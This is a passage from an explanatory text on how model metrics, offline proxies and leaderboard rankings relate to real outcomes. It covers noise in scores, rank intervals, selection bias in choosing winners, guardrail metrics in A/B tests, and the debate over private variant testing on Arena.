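Fine-tuning on a metric helped on that metric. The version tuned on squared error ranks higher on RMSE than on the other two metrics, and the version tuned on the interval score ranks higher on the interval score than on the other two. But the CRLS version is the best RealTabPFN version on all three metrics, and eleven tuned versions beat the interval-score version on the interval score.

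These differences between versions are small. Under the significance test that ScoringBench uses, the average ranks of two of the 51 models must differ by about 8 for the difference to be significant. On the interval score, the CRLS version has an average rank of 10.7 and the interval-score version 15.5, so the difference isn't significant. In the companion study, tuning on squared error lowered RMSE by only about 1% on average.

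That study found the same pattern in a family of rules that differ only in an exponent, which controls how heavily large errors count. The version tuned with an exponent of 0.5 was among the best at every exponent tested, while versions tuned with larger exponents didn't consistently perform best at the exponent they were tuned with. Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the training objective interacts with the length of training, the model's capacity and other settings, but their experiments don't separate these causes. A developer who cares about a particular metric should try several training losses and compare the results on that metric.

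### Fairness and coverage targets

Developers who want a fair model often add a fairness penalty to the prediction loss. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, argue that a single combined loss obscures the trade-off and tends to favour the dominant objective, for example performance over fairness. Suppose the prediction loss is 0.60, the fairness penalty is 0.02, and the two are weighted equally. Removing all the unfairness would lower the total by 0.02, the same as a 3.3% reduction in the prediction loss.

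MOSEL trains one network that takes the weights on the losses as an input. Each training batch comes with randomly drawn weights, so the network learns many trade-offs and the user picks one afterwards. The weights don't act directly on accuracy and fairness, so the user still has to measure both on test data for each setting.

A fairness penalty on scores can also reach zero while the decisions that affect people remain unfair. Suppose training penalises any difference between two groups' average scores. In group X, half the people score 0.8 and half score 0.2. In group Y, everyone scores 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the penalty is zero. But an employer who interviews everyone above 0.6 will interview half of group X and nobody from group Y. If the threshold is 0.4, the employer will interview half of group X and all of group Y.

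ScoringBench includes a case of this. The software package CREPES adjusts a model's forecasts using conformal prediction, which is meant to correct the coverage of intervals, so that a 90% interval contains the outcome about 90% of the time. With this adjustment, TabICLv2 fell from 5th to 32nd on the 90% interval score and from 12th to 31st on CRPS. According to Landsgesell and colleagues, coverage didn't necessarily improve either.

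One reason is that the guarantee applies to average coverage, while ScoringBench measures the miss in each split before averaging. If intervals cover 85% of outcomes in one split and 95% in another, they meet a 90% target on average, but ScoringBench records a five-point miss in both splits. A user who makes one set of predictions and acts on it has more reason to care about the miss in each split. A target can also be missed at the selection stage, as with the rewritten prompts for detecting toxic comments.

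### From offline gains to business gains

Companies call a measurement on stored data *offline* and one on live users *online*. The Netflix Prize is the best-known case where the offline winner never went into service. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings with an RMSE 10% lower than its own system's. Amatriain, then a Netflix employee, explains in *Big & Personal* (2013) that the company wanted better recommendations and chose rating error as a proxy that was easier to measure.

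After a year, the leading team had achieved an 8.43% improvement by combining 107 algorithms. Netflix looked at the two best, which had errors of 0.8914 and 0.8990, and found that a simple blend of them reduced the error to 0.88. Its engineers then had to adapt the two algorithms, because the contest data had 100 million ratings while Netflix had over 5 billion, and because neither algorithm could take in new ratings as members added them. Netflix put both into service and was still using them in 2013.

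The winning entry in the Netflix Prize blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods and decided the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then it had also moved beyond predicting ratings to ordering the titles each member would probably play and enjoy. Amatriain gives a basic version of such an order, a weighted sum of a title's popularity and the member's predicted rating, and the prize covered only the second term.

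The proxy was useful to Netflix, but the last improvements on it brought little benefit. The contest's ranking did not include engineering effort, and its metric no longer matched the company's goal.

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) draws on about 150 customer-facing applications at the travel site Booking.com. One of its main lessons is that better model performance isn't the same as better business performance. Booking.com compared models' offline gains with their gains in conversion, the share of visitors who book, and found a correlation of −0.1, according to Data Science Central, a trade website.

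*How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a study at Amazon, reached a more encouraging result. It compared 114 pairs of models that rank product search results. For each pair, the researchers merged the two models' results into one list, showed it to customers, and recorded which model's products sold more units. They then scored the same models offline on about two million replayed searches, using 36 metrics.

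On the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference in sales, the best offline metrics picked the right model 98 times, or 97%. The worst picked it 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the variation came from how the researchers labelled a good result:

| What the offline metric counts as relevant | Agreement with sales, 101 pairs |
|---|---|
| Whether a customer bought the product after that search | 94% to 97% |
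| How many units customers bought | 94% to 97% |
| An estimated probability of purchase | 66% to 78% |

Metrics that used the estimated probabilities as labels were also slightly better at finding statistically significant differences between models. For the top ten results, one simple metric found a significant difference in 99.2% of model pairs with those labels and in 98.1% with actual purchases. A metric can therefore detect differences reliably and still often give the higher score to the model that sells less.

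The Amazon and Booking.com findings are compatible because Amazon asked which of two models was better, while Booking.com's correlation concerns the size of the gain. If every offline improvement raised sales, but large improvements raised them no more than small ones, offline and online results would agree on direction 100% of the time and the correlation would be zero.

The Booking.com figure may also understate the link. Companies normally test only promising models online, and the resulting narrow range of offline gains weakens the correlation. Booking.com's business also differs from Amazon's. Motohashi (2019) lists some of the difficulties of selling travel in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides explaining the Booking.com paper. People book a few times a year with different wishes each time, their searches contain little information, and a bad trip can't be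 repeated. Amazon's outcome was easier to predict, since its proxy's best labels were purchases on the same site where the outcome was measured.

### Language models on benchmarks and at work

Arena calculates net improvement from real sessions, so it is closer than a benchmark score to measuring how well a model works in use. It only partly agrees with 2026 benchmarks that ranked some of the same models. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 (xHigh) in both the August table and AutomationBench-AA, and GPT 5.6 Sol beat Qwen3.8 Max in both the table and the Dual Exam.

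Other pairs of models change order between evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Opus 5 on the original APEX-Agents tasks from banking, consulting and law, but Claude Opus 5 (High) had the larger gain in Arena's sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in StoreBench's simulated clothing shop, but it is below both in the August table.

A handful of pairs can't show how well benchmarks predict use in general, and the reasoning settings may not match. The tasks also differ, since Arena's users don't all run shops or draft contracts. A company that runs an online shop might learn more from StoreBench than from Arena, even though StoreBench's customers are simulated.

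Net improvement is also partly a proxy, because it draws on users' reactions, and a user can be pleased with an answer that later proves wrong. For a contract, the outcome that matters may be a dispute two years later, and no leaderboard records those disputes.

### Why people still need proxies

Outcomes in real use are slow and expensive to measure. If 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, an ordinary randomised test needs about three million visitors for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.05%. Wang and colleagues add that user feedback is scarce, so a company can test only a few models at a time, and that a bad model drives customers away during the test. Merging two models' results into one list needs far less traffic, but it works only for products that return lists, such as search engines.

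An offline test can compare any number of models without risk to customers. It also lets outsiders work on the problem, as thousands of teams did for the Netflix Prize. Some outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays a ten-year loan, are known too late to help choose this year's model.

The strength of this defence depends on whether anyone has checked the proxy against the outcome. Amazon's researchers had kept the results of earlier online tests, so they could discard the metrics that agreed with sales only two times in three. A company without such results doesn't know how reliably its metric agrees with the outcome. It can still use the metric to drop the clearly weak models, then test the last two or three on real work.

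### Stating all four measurements

Each measurement supports a different claim:

| Measurement | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | One training run got further than another with the same loss and data | A comparison between models trained on different losses |
| Selection metric | Why the developer preferred this version | An unbiased estimate of its quality, because the winner of many comparisons is partly lucky |
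| Test metric | How the model does on new cases like those in the test, by that metric | Its position under another metric |
| Outcome in use | What the model did for those users in that period | What it would do for other users, or at a different threshold or price |

A ranking could list the metrics used to train, select and test each model, along with its cost in use. The entry for classifier C would read "trained on log loss (0.60), selected by AUC (0.90), tested by errors at a threshold of 0.5 (50 of 200), cost in use not measured." A hospital would see from this that the threshold was fixed without regard to the cost of a missed illness, and could ask for the errors at other thresholds. A ranking that listed only the 50 errors would put C last without showing how the threshold was chosen.

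For commercial language models, outsiders can rarely complete such an entry. The August table includes something close to an outcome in use, but omits training loss, how each developer chose the version it released, and scores on a fixed test. Developers may have commercial reasons to keep their training loss and selection method private. An entry marked "not disclosed" or "not measured" would still be useful, because buyers could see which measurements they would have to make themselves.

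## Noise, repeated selection and how much a rank can be trusted

Every score comes from a limited number of test questions, votes or users, so repeating the evaluation would give slightly different scores and perhaps a different order, even with the same weights and candidates. Choosing the top model adds a second problem, because a model that comes first among many has usually had some luck.

### The error in a score and in a difference

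If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the measured accuracy typically lies from the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of 1.3 points. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 77.5% to 82.5%.

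When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone on c, then

difference = (b − c) / n, with SE ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose model A scores 82% and model B scores 80% on the same 1,000 questions. If only A is right on 60 questions and only B is right on 40, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 point and the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96, so A is probably better. If the counts are 160 and 140, the interval runs from −1.4 to 5.4, so the difference isn't statistically significant. A leaderboard would show 82 and 80 in both cases. The two models' separate intervals also overlap in both cases, so overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ.

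Pavão's rule of thumb in *How to judge a competition* is that a classification test needs n = 100/p items, where p is the error rate of the best classifier. If that classifier is wrong 2% of the time, the test needs 5,000 items. The classifier then makes about 100 errors, give or take about 10 by chance, so the test measures its error rate to within roughly a tenth of its value. One more decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many items.

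Pavão also measured how the stability of rankings depends on test size, using models and datasets from the AutoDL competition. At each test size he drew 5,000 random samples and compared the resulting rankings. The rankings were unstable with fewer than 1,000 test items, and for most datasets they hardly changed once the test had 10,000. Ranking closely matched models would require more items. Many agent benchmarks, including AutomationBench, have fewer than 1,000 items.

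### Intervals for ranks

A *bootstrap* turns this uncertainty into an interval for each model's rank:

1. From the n test items, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Score every model on this same draw and rank the models.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and record each model's ranks.
4. For each model, discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of its ranks. The rest form its 95% interval.

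Resampling the test items reuses stored answers, so no model has to run again. It captures the variation that comes from the choice of items, but not from a model's training or from repeated runs. When Pavão resampled whole datasets instead of single items, the competitors' ranks varied more. The wider intervals from resampling datasets are more relevant to a buyer who will use the model on a new kind of data.

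Arena's text leaderboard publishes a similar range called the *rank spread*. Arena defines it as the best and worst rank a model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals. A model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. These are some rows from Arena's table in November 2026:

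| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
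| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

Given the data, the model ranked 9th could be anywhere from 4th to 20th, so the rank column is not a reliable strict order. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be anywhere from 9th to 50th, largely because it had few votes. An OpenAI model with the same score and 43,925 votes had a narrower range, from 13th to 34th.

The spread is approximate. Two models with intervals of ±4 must be more than 8 points apart before Arena separates them. A direct test of the difference would need a gap of only about 5.7 points if their errors are independent. But about one in twenty 95% intervals misses the true score, so on a leaderboard of more than 400 models, about 20 or more intervals probably miss their true scores.

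When the spreads of two models overlap this much, a buyer can reasonably treat them as tied and decide on another metric, such as cost. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) four points above Gemini 3.8 Flash (High), a lead that corresponds to Claude winning about 50.6% of votes between the two. The median cost per task was $0.46 for Claude and $0.01 for Gemini.

Some organisers allow for noise in their ranking rules. In the NIPS Feature Selection Challenge, which Pavão describes, entrants had to classify data accurately using few input variables. The organisers ran a significance test on the errors of each pair of entries. The better entry scored 1 and the worse one −1, or both scored 0 if the difference wasn't significant. The organisers used the share of variables only to break ties, and only when the shares differed by more than 5%.

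Other competitions award prizes based on differences that no statistical test would support. In the Global Wheat Detection challenge, only the top three entrants shared the $15,000 prize, and third place beat fourth by 0.0001.

### The winner's score is too high

Suppose twenty models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and an evaluator tests each on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best measured score will average 82.4%, which is 1.87 standard errors too high. The average excess is 0.56 standard errors for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The winner's published 95% interval doesn't account for picking the best of several scores, so in about 40% of comparisons among twenty such models, the whole interval would lie above 80%.

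If the models really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let τ be the standard deviation of the models' true accuracies. When both the true accuracies and the errors are roughly normal, luck accounts on average for this share of the winner's lead over the average model:

SE² / (SE² + τ²)

If τ equals the standard error, half of the top model's lead is, on average, due to luck. That model is still the best choice, but a buyer should expect it to do worse in a second test.

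Scoring the winner again on items that weren't used to choose it gives a score without selection bias, because luck on the first set of items doesn't carry over. If the total number of items is fixed, though, using only half of them to choose raises the standard error of the scores behind that choice by about 40%, so the evaluator is more likely to choose the wrong model.

Machine-learning competitions often show entrants their scores on one hidden dataset during the contest, then rank them on another at the end. This protects the final result from entrants who tune their models to the first dataset. Pavão cites an analysis of 120 Kaggle competitions, which found that such overfitting was uncommon.

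The final ranking is also a selection. Organisers want the method that will do best on future problems, but the more entrants there are, the more likely it is that a lucky one wins. Pavão calls this risk "organizer overfitting" and suggests using the first stage to filter entrants. If all the entrants were equally good, cutting a final from 100 to 5 would reduce the winner's expected overestimate from 2.5 standard errors to 1.2. It is hard to determine how many entrants to keep, and the cautious option is to drop only those who can't beat the organisers' own baseline.

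### Lucky passes

Noise also affects which candidates meet a constraint. Suppose a bank requires a fraud detector to flag at most 5% of honest payments, and tests each candidate on 1,000 of them. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5.5% produces 55 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. It has about a 27% chance of producing 50 or fewer and passing. If the bank tests twenty such detectors and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.73²⁰, or 99.8%. Real detectors make some of the same mistakes, so the actual chance would lie between 27% and 99.8%.

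Ranking the detectors that pass makes this worse. A detector that flags more payments usually catches more fraud and raises more false alarms. If the bank picks the passing detector that catches the most fraud, it will tend to pick one that is really over the limit and passed by chance.

A stricter rule passes a candidate only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below the limit. With 1,000 honest payments and a one-sided 95% bound, a detector may raise at most 38 false alarms. The 95% applies to each candidate separately. To keep the chance of passing any unsafe candidate among twenty to 5%, the bank can allow a 0.25% chance of error for each one, which lowers the maximum to 31 false alarms.

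| True false-positive rate | Passes with at most 50 | Passes with at most 38 | Passes with at most 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% | 94% | 62% |
| 4% | 95% | 41% | 8% |
| 4.5% | 80% | 16% | 2% |
| 5.5% | 27% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 6% | 10% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The stricter rule rejects many good detectors. One with a true rate of 4% meets the bank's requirement but would fail the 38-alarm rule more than half the time. More test data makes such rejections rarer. With 10,000 honest payments, the single-candidate rule allows a measured rate of up to 4.6%, and a detector with a true rate of 4% almost always passes. If the bank can't collect more data, it has to decide whether rejecting a good detector or accepting a bad one would cost it more.

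Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, measured the effect on a choice among plans instead of models. Each plan spends a ride-hailing company's limited budget on extra pay for drivers in some zones of a city. The payments attract drivers from neighbouring zones, so the plan that adds the most trips can leave riders worse off in zones that already have long waits. The company therefore sets a maximum loss for those zones.

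In a simulation based on 3.1 million trips in New York, a rule that used the estimates without adjustment exceeded the limit in 16% of its selections. Kim and colleagues' rule subtracts two margins from each plan's estimate. One allows for chance errors across all the plans at once, and the other allows for bias from estimating effects the company rarely observed. This rule exceeded the limit in 2 of 3,571 selections, or 0.06%. In about a quarter of the simulated runs, it selected no plan and kept the existing arrangement. Its guarantee depends on correct assumptions about how zones affect one another, and Kim and colleagues warn that leaving out some of these effects can invalidate it.

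### One metric must improve and the others must not get worse

Companies often test a change to a product on live users by showing the new version to a random group and the old one to everybody else. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule behind such decisions at the music service Spotify. At its core, the rule has two conditions for releasing a change:

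1. At least one *success metric*, such as minutes of music played, is significantly better.
2. Every *guardrail metric*, such as minutes of podcasts played, is significantly *non-inferior*, which means that the data rule out a drop larger than a margin set in advance.

The success metrics need a stricter significance level, because each is another chance to succeed by luck. To keep the overall risk of a false success at 5% with S success metrics, each test has to use a significance level of 5%/S.

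The guardrails don't need this. If a change lowers one guardrail by the full margin, the company can release it only if that guardrail passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Each additional guardrail is another condition to meet, so it can only make a wrong release less likely.

Good changes have the opposite problem, because they must pass every guardrail. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each one and the metrics are independent, its chance of passing all G of them is 0.8^G. That is 41% for four guardrails and under 11% for ten. The remedy is more statistical power, meaning a higher chance that each test detects what is really there, and this takes more users. If the company accepts a probability β of missing a good change, Schultzberg and colleagues design each test to have a power of

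1 − β / (G + 1)

With β at 20% and four guardrails, each test needs 96% power. For a one-sided guardrail test at the 5% level, raising power from 80% to 96% takes about 1.9 times as many users.

Spotify's full rule also blocks a release if any metric gets significantly worse or if a check finds faulty data. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a beneficial change under this rule, with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks, all independent. When they divided the significance level by the number of tests without adding users, the change was released in 32% of cases. With no corrections, it was released in 26%, because the extra checks raised more false alarms. With the corrections above and larger samples, it was released in 86%.

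Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, applied several corrections to 1,296 Spotify experiments. The median experiment had two success metrics and four guardrails. Bonferroni's method, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, approved 23.1% of the changes when it counted only success metrics and 22.7% when it wrongly counted guardrails too. Holm's method, which relaxes the threshold after each significant result, approved 27.7% with the correct count and about 23% with the wrong one. Testing with no correction approved 32.3%. Nobody knows the true effects in these experiments, so we can't tell from the approval rates which method made better decisions. Schultzberg argues that many of the extra approvals under looser methods would be mistakes, because most product changes don't move the metrics.

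The guardrail argument covers a single change. Suppose a company tests twenty independent variants that each improve a success metric but harm one guardrail by the full margin. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Kim and colleagues choose among many candidates, so they correct for this.

Checking results early creates more chances of a false success. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) simulated experiments with three metrics and five looks at the accumulating data. Shortcuts found a real effect up to 90% of the time, but their rate of false successes was several times the intended 5%. An O'Brien-Fleming rule, which requires very strong evidence early on and relaxes later, kept the error rate under control and found the effect 78% of the time when it tested one primary metric at every look. Splitting the significance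 level equally over the three metrics reduced the detection rate to 65%.

### Submitting only the best variant

A developer can also create selection bias by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena (now Arena's text leaderboard) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of private variants.

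To see how much chance alone could affect a model's score, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops these models and competes on the leaderboard.

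Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who can hide the lower score can benefit from that noise by publishing only the higher one. Arena also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed.

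The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two simulated figures for how much private testing raises the best score: about 100 points with 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points with 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated variants differ. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena distinguishes finding a better model, which it considers part of a benchmark's job, from benefiting from noise. It estimated that noise alone would add about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

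The earlier multipliers give nearly the same answer. In the November 2026 table, models with about 3,000 votes have intervals of around ±11 points, which implies a standard error of about 5.6. The best of 50 identical variants would therefore score about 2.25 × 5.6 = 13 points too high. That is more than the 11 points between fourth and eleventh place in the same table, although Arena calls such boosts minimal.

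Arena is right that the bias shrinks as new votes arrive. If the votes from before the release stay in the calculation, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones removes 40% of it. In May 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, adopted a related rule (LMArena, 2025). If a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score is labelled "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. But the expected overestimate grows slowly with the number of variants. The best of ten identical variants would already score about 9 points too high on average, with no label.

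Singh, Nan and colleagues had asked for a stronger remedy, in which Arena would publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Under the 2025 policy, Arena still shared the results of unreleased models only with their developers. A later policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release, and Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if it differs. That stops a developer from releasing a different model under a good score, but the score can still be the best of several variants. If Arena printed the number of private variants beside each new model's score, readers could estimate how much of a narrow lead might be luck.
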